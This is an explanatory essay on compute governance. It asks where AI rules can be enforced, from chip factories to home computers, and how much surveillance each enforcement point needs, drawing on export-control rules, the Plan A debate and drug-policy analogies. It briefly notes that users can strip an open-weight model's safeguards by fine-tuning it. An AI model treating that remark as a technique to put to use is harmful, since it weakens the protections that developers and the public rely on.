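# Where AI rules are enforced, and how much surveillance they need

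## From chip factory to personal computer: the places where an AI rule can be enforced

Governments can enforce a rule on artificial intelligence (AI) at the factory that makes AI chips, the data centre that houses them, the company that trains a model on them, the website that offers the model for download, or the personal computer that runs it. Each is an enforcement point, a place where an authority can check for compliance and act on a breach. An enforcement point is also a chokepoint if most of the regulated activity has to pass through it and few parties run it. The choice of enforcement point is partly technical, but it also affects civil liberties, because a state that audits a chip factory exercises a different kind of power from one that searches home computers.

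The question became pressing in July 2026, when the nonprofit AI Futures Project released *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), a scenario it offers as a recommendation, not a prediction. The group wants to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. It would do this mainly through a deal under which the United States and China track the world's AI chips. Several critics called this an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". The technology writer Ramez Naam, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), granted that the plan's intent is anti-authoritarian but said its proposals violate at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect free speech and bar unreasonable searches. The blogger Scott Alexander answered in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance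 State* (2026) that the chip rules resemble existing controls on prescription medicines and need no surveillance state. Alexander is not neutral, since some of his writing went into Plan A.

Much of this disagreement depends on who controls what, and how many parties are in control. The easiest way to see this is to follow one model from the chips to the people who use it.

### Chips and their buyers

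Training and running a large AI model takes a great deal of processing power, or compute. The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), the total number of arithmetic operations it uses. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) estimate that the compute behind leading systems grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years.

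Regulators are drawn to compute rather than to data or algorithms for four reasons. Large AI projects need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Chips are physical goods, so a government can withhold them from a particular buyer, which is much harder to do with an idea or a file. Regulators can count chips and measure their speed. Very few companies carry out the key steps of the supply chain.

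According to Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a handful of companies design AI chips, including Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, and a handful manufacture them, including TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China. TSMC alone makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*.

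Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip that costs about $40,000 by Alexander's figure. The research organisation Epoch AI keeps the most detailed public count. It draws on financial reports and analyst estimates for chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that these suppliers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

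A few buyers take most AI chips. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has disclosed that its top four or five customers brought in about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the largest of the cloud companies known as hyperscalers, together owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. A regulator who dealt with these five companies would therefore reach most of the world's AI compute. The remaining 29% would be harder to reach because its owners are smaller and nobody has a complete list of them. Epoch AI says its own data miss some of the world's chips.

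### Data centres and the companies that train models

Owners install the chips in data centres. Epoch AI counts a group of neighbouring buildings, usually within 10 km of each other, as one AI data centre if they share a hardware owner or operator and run hardware specialised for AI. The largest is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with about 1.5 million H100-equivalents and a power draw of 1,246 megawatts. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey of 500 systems, found that the leading machine of March 2025 had 200,000 chips and needed 300 megawatts. Buildings of this kind are hard to hide, and Epoch makes its estimates from satellite images, construction permits and knowledge of how companies build such sites.

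In November 2025 Epoch AI tracked 13 large American sites, with about 15% of the H100-equivalents then delivered worldwide. Epoch's *AI data centers* (2026) reports that by September 2026 it covered 86 sites, with an estimated 44% of global AI compute. Its list now has 99. Roughly a hundred sites therefore hold nearly half of the world's AI compute. The rest is in sites that Epoch has not mapped, which are probably smaller on average and, if so, far more numerous.

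Inside some of these buildings, a developer trains a model. During training, computers work through a large body of data and repeatedly adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Inference is the later work of running the finished model to answer requests. Heim and colleagues point out that the two look different from outside, because a cluster that serves customers needs constant internet traffic, while a training cluster typically reads data stored on site.

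Very few companies train frontier models, which are among the most capable in the world. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five of the top developers, and even a generous count of their serious rivals would not go far beyond the low tens. These companies are concentrated in the United States and China, which account for nearly all estimated frontier training compute in a chart that Dror Poleg (2026) built from Epoch's database of notable models, though that database does not include every model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should make use of this concentration by placing its duties on large developers rather than on particular models or uses.

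AI developers often don't own the data centers they use. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute from firms such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. An authority that wants to know about a training run can therefore question both the developer and the data center's owner and compare their answers.

Most AI compute does not belong to the specialist AI companies. One Epoch AI researcher's best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million in operation. Epoch AI explains that Google's share is split between its AI laboratory, other internal uses and outside cloud customers. A rule that covered every AI data centre would therefore cover a great deal of computing that has nothing to do with training a frontier model. Data centres are a less narrow target than their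 small number of owners suggests, because those owners have many tenants.

### Weights, hubs and personal devices

When training ends, the developer has a file of weights. Anyone who has that file can run the model on suitable hardware without needing the training data or repeating the training.

The developer can keep the model file private. Users then send requests to a data centre, where the provider runs the model and returns the answers. Although there may be an enormous number of users, every request passes through the provider, who can refuse it, record it or close the user's account.

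The alternative is to publish the file as an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), the developer cannot then recall the model, and users can get round its safeguards, for instance by fine-tuning it (training it a little further). Few developers publish the strongest open-weight models, because they are expensive to train. Alexander puts the training cost of the most recent ones at more than $100 million and says that most open-weight models come from China.

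Publishers usually place their weights on a model hub, a website that hosts such files for download. Large hubs are also few, and Hugging Face is the best known. A hub is a much weaker chokepoint than a chip factory because weights, unlike chips, are easy to copy, and anyone who has downloaded them can pass them on without going back to the hub. An article in Just Security likewise describes Chinese open-weight models as spreading in ways far harder to contain than physical supply chains.

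A business that downloads the model may run it on its own servers or on rented ones. An individual may run a smaller model at home on a consumer GPU, a graphics processor sold for personal computers that can also run AI models and train them on a small scale. The number of parties rises sharply at this stage. The world has billions of phones and computers, and although only some of them could run a capable model, even a small fraction would be many millions of machines, most of them privately owned.

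Personal computers are poorly suited to training frontier models. Alexander cites Plan A's estimate that training a single frontier model would require linking 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world. He adds that the largest successful decentralised training run so far reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and that it used data-centre chips in different locations. Running a model takes far less compute than training it, so a home computer may be able to run a model it could never have trained. A rule about training and a rule about use can therefore apply to entirely different people, even when they concern the same model.

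### Four questions about invasiveness

Counting the parties shows how many an inspector has to visit, but not what each inspection involves. How invasive a rule is depends on the answers to four questions.

A rule may cover a few companies that buy chips by the thousand or everyone who rents a server for an afternoon. Heim and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies to verify the identity only of customers who directly buy large amounts of AI compute. They think this would place almost no privacy burden on consumers.

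Inspections of the same data centre can examine different things. Operators can already see how many chips a customer uses, which type and when, and how much internet traffic goes in and out. An inspector might ask only for those figures, or might also ask to see the code of a training run or the text that users type.

Enforcement methods differ in how often they require checks. The UN Scientific Advisory Board discusses a system in which a developer notifies its government before training a highly capable model, and the compute provider confirms the notice before granting access. This requires one check per large run. The board also discusses power meters that detect tampering and report on the chips' energy use over time. These would monitor the chips continuously but provide relatively little information.

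The force behind a rule can vary. At the mild end, an authority imposes a fine or withdraws a licence. Plan A goes further and would eventually equip chips with software that lets either the United States or China halt them. Alexander's example of force against individuals is the ban on cocaine, which brought no-knock raids, stop-and-frisk searches and drug-sniffing dogs at airports.

How broadly a rule applies does not determine how invasive its enforcement is. A government could regulate only five companies and still demand to read everything their customers write. It could also ban a file on every computer in the country and never search for it.

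### The claim and two objections to it

Alexander's defence of Plan A rests on the more general claim that how invasive enforcement has to be depends on where it happens. Inspectors can enforce a rule about making chips or training very large models by visiting a few factories and large data centres, leaving ordinary people alone. But a rule against copying or running a model can be broken on any suitable machine, so an authority that wants full compliance has to look at personal computers. On this view, a training cap (a legal limit on the compute a developer may use to train a model) is much less invasive to enforce than a distribution limit (a rule against publishing, hosting, copying or possessing the weights of certain models). Plan A's own ban on new open-weight models tests this distinction. Alexander calls the ban a real loss of freedom, but he says it would work by stopping companies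 from training such models, without searching anybody's computer.

Critics object that inspecting only a few companies could still put many people under observation. If most of the public's AI use runs through a small number of data centres, a government with access to them may be able to see what all those users do, and may find this easier than watching people one by one. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), who helped to develop the idea of regulating compute, also warn that careless versions of it carry significant risks to privacy and could centralise power.

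Another objection is that training keeps getting cheaper. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, and that better chips make compute cheaper. Alexander concedes that AIs which take city-sized data centres to train today may take only academic-grade hardware in future. A cap enforced at large data centres would then miss some of the models it was meant to prevent, and a government that still wanted to prevent them would have to inspect smaller clusters, then perhaps consumer GPUs. Enforcement creep is this shift from policing a few large parties to policing many small ones because the first rule fails to achieve its aim.

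## Why the number of places changes how much must be watched

When a government enforces a rule through a few companies, it usually asks them to police somebody else. Chip makers that must refuse a sale, or cloud companies that must refuse a rental, may not want to train a forbidden model themselves. They matter to enforcement because anyone who does needs their chips or computers.

Legal scholars developed a theory of such arrangements long before anyone proposed one for AI. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct they neither committed nor chiefly profited from, but might have been able to prevent. His examples included accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud, and employers who hire workers without immigration papers. He used "gatekeeper liability" for duties on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their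 cooperation, as an auditor does by refusing to sign a company's accounts.

### When gatekeepers work and when they fail

Without gatekeepers, an authority has to find wrongdoers one at a time, often after the damage is done. Gilson (1990) studied this problem in one narrow setting, lawsuits pursued for strategic ends. He thought that punishing litigants afterwards would inevitably miss some, and considered using their lawyers as gatekeepers instead. That raises the questions of whether lawyers can detect the misconduct, whether they will want to stop it, and whether their clients will let them.

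Cloud companies are fairly good at detection, since they can already see how many chips each customer uses. They are less certain to act, because the developers they would have to refuse are often their large customers. A customer turned away by one provider will also try the next. Gatekeeping therefore works best where every provider has the same duty and customers can't easily go abroad or build their own data centres.

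Finance has a long record of unwilling gatekeepers. *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?* (Partnoy, 2001) examined the banks, accountants and law firms that vouch for companies selling securities. The banks had conflicts of interest and frequently missed fraud. They rarely paid damages, partly because the companies they vouched for generally covered their losses. Accounting firms often lacked independence. Partnoy pointed out that a gatekeeper that wants to maximise profit will weigh the immediate gains from a false certificate against the later harm to its reputation, and may decide to issue the certificate.

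A determined client can fool even an honest gatekeeper. Partnoy cites managers at Aurora Foods who allegedly deceived their auditors by disabling accounting software and keeping a second set of books. An AI developer might likewise split a training run among several accounts or disguise it as ordinary customer traffic. Partnoy proposed making gatekeepers pay a share of any fraud damages, even if they had been careful. A cloud company under such a rule would have good reason to monitor its customers more closely, which would help enforcement but reduce the customers' privacy.

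Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* examines large firms that regulators use as enforcers. These firms must include in their contracts a right to inspect the third parties they deal with, and must pressure or punish violators. Van Loo considers this a promising tool for regulators with few resources, but warns that poor design would create a large area of unaccountable authority. The number of companies a government inspects can therefore understate how many people are being watched.

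Personal computers usually have no gatekeeper. The person who might break the rule owns the machine and can run a file on it without anyone's permission. Unless the law requires a company such as the operating system's maker to scan the device, the authorities have to find the individuals who break the rule.

### A simple model of detection

The simple model below illustrates how quickly this becomes difficult. Its inputs are round numbers chosen for convenience, and nobody has measured the real values.

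Suppose a rule covers N parties, a share v of them would break it, and the government can tolerate T undetected breaches in each round of inspections. There are then N × v rule-breakers. If inspectors catch a fraction d of them, N × v × (1 − d) escape on average. To keep that number at or below T, inspectors need

d ≥ 1 − T / (N × v).

If 1% of 500 data centres would break a training cap, there are five rule-breakers. A government that can tolerate one escape must catch the other four, a detection rate of 80%. A rule against keeping certain weights might instead cover 100 million personal devices. Even if the violation rate were a hundred times lower, at 0.01%, there would be 10,000 rule-breakers, and catching all but one would require a detection rate of 99.99%.

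Inspections also produce false alarms. If they wrongly flag 0.1% of innocent parties, they would flag about one innocent data centre every two rounds, and the operator could presumably clear the matter up by opening its records. Nearly nine in ten data centre alarms would be real. Among the devices, the same error rate would flag about 100,000 innocent owners in every round. They would outnumber the guilty owners flagged by ten to one, so an alarm would be weak evidence against any owner.

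The detection rate also determines how many parties inspectors have to visit. If they choose at random and never miss a breach where they look, they must inspect 400 of the 500 data centres, or all but 10,000 of the 100 million devices. If each inspection catches only 90% of the breaches present, they must inspect 445 data centres, or check every device four times, assuming that each check misses breaches independently. The device checks would also raise about 400,000 false alarms.

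Only the product N × v enters the formula, so a large population would be easy to police if very few people broke the rule. But for an 80% detection rate to suffice among 100 million device owners, no more than one in 20 million could be breaking it. Because v depends partly on enforcement, a government might try to lower it by threatening severe penalties. It would then need less inspection but more force, which is also part of invasiveness.

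Police usually follow leads rather than search at random, and good leads would let them skip most of the innocent owners. A tip from an acquaintance intrudes little on the public's privacy, but few people would know what is on a neighbour's hard drive. Systematic leads would come from watching downloads, purchases or network traffic, which means some monitoring of many people before police thoroughly search a few of them.

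*Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized*, a post in the newsletter From the New World that opposes much of the AI regulatory agenda, accepts that hardware is the easiest thing to restrict. It predicts that a full crackdown on AI would take orders of magnitude more force than a partial one on hardware. Its author would in theory accept a neutral cap on compute as a compromise, but he expects politics to spoil it. He objects to the registry that such controls need, arguing that a state that demands complete knowledge of an industry will go on to demand complete control over it. Having few sites to watch does not answer this objection, and may make the problem worse, because a complete register of 500 sites is easy to keep.

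### Scarce chips and copyable weights

How many escapes a government can tolerate depends on how much damage each one does, and chips differ sharply from weights here. Sastry and colleagues class trained models, along with data and algorithms, as non-rivalrous goods, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others. Chips are rivalrous, because a chip working on a secret training run can do nothing else, and someone who hides 1,000 chips has far too few to train a frontier model. A training cap can therefore miss many small stashes and still largely work, provided that nobody can pool them.

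Model weights are easy to copy. A model with a trillion weights fills 500 gigabytes at 4 bits each. A connection of 100 megabits per second can send that in about 11 hours, and the sender keeps the file. If every holder passed it to one new person every 11 hours, one copy would become a million in a little over nine days. The actual spread would take longer, because people would not share the file so consistently and many home connections upload more slowly. Still, one copy that inspectors miss can undo a distribution limit that succeeded everywhere else.

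It is also hard to see who is using a copy of a model. From the New World quotes Sastry and colleagues as saying that individual copies run on relatively little compute, which makes it extremely difficult to detect the computers involved. They add that hackers or insiders could steal weights that a developer never published.

In the model, all this lowers T. The detection rates for the same data centres and devices change as follows:

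| Undetected breaches tolerated per round (T) | 500 data centres, 1% break the rule | 100 million devices, 0.01% break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | no inspection needed | no inspection needed |
| 100 | no inspection needed | 99% |
| 1 | 80% | 99.99% |
| 0.05 (one every 20 rounds) | 99% | 99.9995% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

The number of parties matters most in the middle of the table. The government can leave both groups alone at the top, where rules tolerate a great many breaches, and has to catch everyone in both groups at the bottom, where rules tolerate none. For rules at either end, the claim that data centres are easier to police than devices therefore needs further support.

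### Hidden data centres and harmless users

Even one hidden data centre may be too many, because the owner of an illegally trained model can copy its weights as easily as any others. If the cap exists to prevent a model that could cause a catastrophe, a government can hardly accept missing one rule-breaker in five. The tolerance of one escape is also only an average. If inspectors have an 80% chance of catching each of five rule-breakers, they will miss at least one in about two rounds out of three.

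A government that accepts only one escape in 20 rounds needs to detect 99% of breaches, so its inspectors have to visit almost every data centre. The two detection rates are then nearly the same, but total inspection covers 500 industrial sites in one case and 100 million private machines in the other. The stronger version of the argument therefore seems to be that having few enforcement points makes thorough inspection possible without involving most of the population, even if it doesn't always permit lax inspection.

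Inspectors also have more time to catch a training run, because a large one lasts weeks or months, while a file transfer can be over in half a day. If each round of inspections catches 80% of illegal runs, and the rounds are independent, two rounds during a run catch 96% and three catch more than 99%.

The formula assumes that inspectors know all N parties, so a data centre that isn't on their list escapes every round, however carefully they examine the others. Epoch AI's public map covers less than half of the world's AI compute. A government with access to chip sales and electricity records could do better within its own borders, but it would have much more difficulty finding a site that a rival state was deliberately hiding. The effort needed would then depend on how much of the country inspectors had to search.

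Small users may not matter, because some harms need scale. A model that is dangerous only when thousands of copies run together, for instance to flood a country with personalised propaganda, is no great threat on one home computer. The government could then ignore individual device owners and concentrate on data centres, where the model can be run in bulk. A limit on distributing the model would need no home searches, even if many copies leaked.

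Other harms don't need large-scale computing, and a single user with a single file may be enough to cause them. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale AI compute and non-AI compute out of compute governance, which would protect ordinary users. They acknowledge that their approach is limited by narrow models that have dangerous capabilities but need little compute, and say that small-scale uses that pose major risks, such as specialised military AI, will probably require other measures. The exemption that keeps inspectors out of people's homes would also cover these models. How much a government loses by it depends on which harms the government fears, which can't be worked out from the number of data centres.

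### The refinery and the car

Economists have faced a similar choice about where to tax pollution. *The Design of a Carbon Tax* (Metcalf and Weisbach, 2009) found that the United States could cover 80% of its greenhouse gas emissions by collecting a tax at fewer than 3,000 points, and almost 90% at a modest additional cost.

The difference is largest for oil. The country had 146 refineries and 247 million registered motor vehicles, or about 1.7 million vehicles for each refinery. Natural gas came from almost 450,000 wells, but the 500 largest operators accounted for more than 93% of production. Enforcing upstream is useful when it involves fewer parties, which isn't always the case. Coal came from 1,438 mines, and only 1,470 coal-fired generating units burned nearly all of it, so moving upstream gained hardly anything. Metcalf and Weisbach still preferred the mines because they also release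 methane, which the same taxpayer could account for.

Collecting a carbon tax at the refinery works because a given amount of fuel releases the same carbon wherever someone burns it, so the tax inspector can measure the fuel without monitoring drivers. The economic effect is also the same whichever company pays the tax, since the cost is passed on in prices.

AI chips are like fuel in some ways, but their effects depend more on how people use them. Burning a barrel of oil has a predictable effect on the climate, while people may use a chip to train a forbidden model, answer customers' questions or design a drug. An inspector who counts chips at the factory can learn how much computing power exists, but not what anyone will do with it. If a rule covers how chips are used, somebody has to check after the chips leave the factory.

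Metcalf and Weisbach also describe the limits of their method. Cattle were the largest single source of American methane, and their emissions don't pass through a facility such as a refinery where they could be taxed. They suggested a tax per head based on average emissions, with a lower rate for farmers who prove that they feed their cattle an approved diet. They thought a tax on methane that escapes from gas fields was probably unrealistic. In general, they proposed widening the tax until the benefit of including another source no longer exceeds the cost of administering it, which left about a tenth of emissions untaxed.

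A carbon tax can tolerate such gaps because an untaxed tonne does no more harm than any other, but a limit on distributing a dangerous model can't assume the same of a copy that escapes. Metcalf and Weisbach were also designing a tax rather than evaluating one, and they noted that no carbon-pricing scheme at the time collected upstream. Their counts show that a government could tax most emissions by collecting from a few thousand parties, but not how polluters would try to avoid the tax.

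### What happened when the government shut down two suppliers

The American campaign against methamphetamine is more instructive about evasion. The drug's main ingredients, ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, are also ordinary cold medicines. Making them takes a complex, large-scale industrial process, so the authorities could cut off supply at a chokepoint before the ingredients reached illegal laboratories. A federal law let the Drug Enforcement Administration revoke a distributor's registration without proving criminal intent. In May 1995, the agency shut down two suppliers that appear to have provided more than half of the ingredients used to make the drug.

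Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, measured what happened after the authorities acted against just two companies. The price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50%, admissions for treatment by 35%, and use among arrestees by 55%. Property and violent crime did not fall substantially. The overall effect was still very large by the standards of drug enforcement.

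The price returned to its original level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests approached their old levels within 18 months. Shostack's *It's hard to change a market* quotes Dobkin and Nicosia, who attributed the temporary success to a highly concentrated market for the ingredients. They doubted that anyone could repeat it with cocaine or heroin, whose sources of supply are less centralised.

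The controls later spread from wholesalers to shoppers, as *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) describes. A 1988 law covered bulk powder but not processed forms such as tablets. Congress extended the rules to some tablets in 1993 and tightened them in 1996 and 2000, but kept an exemption for blister packs. Each time, drug producers switched to whatever remained unregulated, and many eventually turned to packets of cold medicine from ordinary shops. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states limited how much of these medicines a customer could buy and required shops to keep them out of customers' reach. Most of those states also required customers to show identification, and 24 required a logbook of purchasers. Federal law then applied similar rules nationwide. This is a fairly clear case of enforcement creep, in which controls on a few bulk suppliers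 grew into records of ordinary people buying cold medicine.

The wider controls did less to reduce use of the drug. Dobkin and colleagues estimate that the controls cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36% and domestic production by about 25%. This was a benefit, since the laboratories leave toxic waste. But the researchers found no evidence of a change in consumption, drug arrests or the quality-adjusted price. Users seem to have obtained the drug from elsewhere, and imports from Mexico rose at around the same time. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker reached a similar conclusion about laws that made the medicines available only on prescription. Such laws can reduce the number of small laboratories, but production may move out of state and leave use much the same.

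The comparison between the two suppliers and the pharmacy counter is imperfect. The market had changed in the meantime, and Dobkin and colleagues describe the 1995 disruption as one of the largest and most abrupt in any developed country in 40 years. Still, it partly supports the claim about enforcement points, because action against two suppliers did more, with less intrusion, than rules that affected anyone buying cold medicine. It also complicates the claim, because that action left demand in place, and the search for new supplies led to restrictions on ordinary customers. Whether a similar control on AI chips would last longer depends heavily on how hard it is to replace a supplier that has been shut off, and a chip factory is far harder to replace than a chemical wholesaler.

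## Chip factories and chip sales

A chip factory is hard to replace because so few companies can build or equip one. Making the most advanced chips requires machines that print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. Other essential tools come from a few firms, such as Tokyo Electron in Japan. A government with power over these toolmakers can affect who makes advanced chips years before the first chip is sold.

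Sastry and colleagues give four reasons for regulating compute rather than data or algorithms: detectability, excludability, quantifiability and supply chain concentration. These properties do not all hold equally well when someone sells a chip.

Detectability helps an inspector find a large data centre, but not a crate of unused chips. Excludability, the seller's power to refuse a buyer, matters most at the first sale, because the buyer can later resell the chips or rent them to someone on another continent.

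American export rules measure compute with a score called total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores a little under 16,000. Designers can keep chips below any fixed limit, and sales of those chips can be large. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the China region in the three months to October 2026.

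Supply chain concentration is probably the most important of the four factors here. Sastry and colleagues describe the chip supply chain as highly inelastic, so new suppliers can't fill a gap as quickly as they did in the market for methamphetamine ingredients.

Sastry and colleagues also propose limits on what governments do with this power. They want governments to leave out small-scale and non-AI compute, and to use compute controls only for risks serious enough to justify acting in advance. They also want governments to develop checking methods that protect privacy, review the list of controlled technologies periodically, and attach legal and procedural safeguards to every control. They use "AI chips" to mean high-end data-centre chips, not the processors in phones and laptops.

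Politicians have largely accepted excluding consumer hardware, although American export limits have covered a few powerful gaming cards. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill that would require licences for chips above one performance level and ban sales of chips above a higher level to certain countries. Its sponsor, Brian Mast, said he should have no say over chips for Xbox games, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

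### From the factory to the first buyer

Export controls can take effect when a factory receives an order. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, sets out how factories and chip-packaging companies should check their customers. A factory must presume that an advanced chip is meant for data centres, and therefore needs a licence, unless the designer has official approval or the factory can rebut the presumption in another permitted way. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a November 2026 rule narrowed those other options. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that designers based in some friendly countries, including Israel, now face immediate disruption unless they already have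 approval.

Plan A would go further by making chip factories register with the government and accept inspections. With a register of output, an authority can compare the chips that left the factories with the chips that known owners can show an auditor. The two totals have to match very closely, because a system that is very accurate by the standards of most industries can still miss enough chips for a serious training run, if somebody could bring them together. Suppose factories had registered all of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, and auditors could account for 99% of them. The missing 1% would be 200,000, as many chips as the leading AI supercomputer of March 2025 contained.

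Under Plan A, chip buyers such as Google would have to register, admit inspectors and ask permission before reselling chips. American law controls exports, so it does not require this of an American company that buys chips at home. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), sellers before November 2026 needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, or to companies based in China and other restricted countries, wherever those companies took delivery.

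### What exporters have to prove

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the restriction on selling Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to users in China and Macau. Before it took effect on 15 January 2026, officials presumed that they would refuse any licence for these sales. They now consider each application separately, provided that the exporter meets a long list of conditions.

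Some of the conditions protect American supply. The exporter must show that the sale won't delay orders from customers in the United States. For any given product, the total processing power it ships to China and Macau must also stay below half of what it has shipped within the United States. Other conditions concern the buyer. The exporter must obtain a description of how the buyer checks its own customers, describe the security of the site, and list any intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. A buyer that rents out the chips may not give undisclosed users the weights of models trained on those chips without the agency's permission.

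An independent laboratory based in the United States must also review every shipment to confirm that the chips are no faster than the exporter claims. The laboratory may choose a sample to test. The agency expected about 100 more licence applications a year and estimated that submitting each one would take just under half an hour, which almost certainly excludes the time needed to gather the evidence.

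In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander uses this rule to argue that Plan A's critics already live under comparable controls and never noticed. He says the Trump administration had already required chipmakers to accept customer checks, limits on sharing weights, site security and laboratory tests of "all chips". The rule is narrower than his summary. It applies only to companies seeking licences for China and Macau, not to domestic sales, and it lets laboratories test samples instead of every chip. It shows that officials consider such checks practical, but not that Americans have accepted them for domestic buyers. The rule may also have been little used, since Nvidia said in November that it had stopped selling licensed H200s.

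The November rule reaches much further. A Chinese company that can't buy chips can still rent them in a foreign data centre, and the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) to prevent this. Since 19 November 2026, a supplier has needed a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. That is roughly 760 H100s, or about $30 million at Alexander's price. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers. It also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that chips will be diverted. American companies are exempt in those five countries if the required reports are filed, and Katten's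 *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says these are monthly.

Suppliers can't avoid the rule by not asking questions. They should keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether restricted companies own or control them, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Katten warns that if the data centre refuses to provide this information, the law presumes the supplier knew of a forbidden use. This is the kind of gatekeeper chain Van Loo described, in which the government questions the supplier, the supplier questions the data centre, and the data centre questions its customers.

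The threshold exempts individuals and small businesses from licensing. Some small tenants may still face checks, because a data centre may need to know who owns a customer before it can tell whether that customer's use counts towards the limit. These checks concern corporate ownership and quantities of compute, so a supplier can comply without reading anybody's prompts.

Both rules are weak on the procedural safeguards that Sastry and colleagues recommend. The agency issued the January rule without public consultation, as export control law allows, and may disqualify a testing laboratory "at any time and for any reason". The November rule took effect the day it was published, with 60 days for comments afterwards.

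### Checking where a chip is after the sale

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, is meant to let the government check whether a chip stayed at its licensed destination. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. Eastland reports that in early December congressional leaders agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The Act was not yet law. The same package includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act, which would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment.

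Descriptions of the Chip Security Act differ on how much tracking it requires. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* cites a congressional statement that the act requires the Commerce Department to introduce location verification. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the committee's version doesn't force companies to build in location tracking or remote shut-off, and accepts existing security practices. The difference comes from the act's wording, which Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. It requires a "chip security mechanism" within a year of enactment, which could be software, hardware or periodic audits at the buyer's site, as the Commerce Department chooses. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that owners can prepare for periodic audits and argues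 that inspections should be random or come at very short notice, as in nuclear safeguards.

The most demanding option is a ping. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip whose reply arrives within two milliseconds must be less than 300 kilometres away. A dishonest owner can make a chip seem farther from the server than it is, but not nearer. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That accuracy is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but it might not separate Singapore from the Malaysian city across the strait, and it could not show which building a chip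 is in.

Nvidia objected publicly through its trade association, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, recalled that Nvidia's own representatives had reacted differently in technical discussions, saying "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when reporters asked it to confirm Foster's account. The bill text that Rehman quotes requires only techniques that are feasible when the act becomes law, which answers part of the association's complaint.

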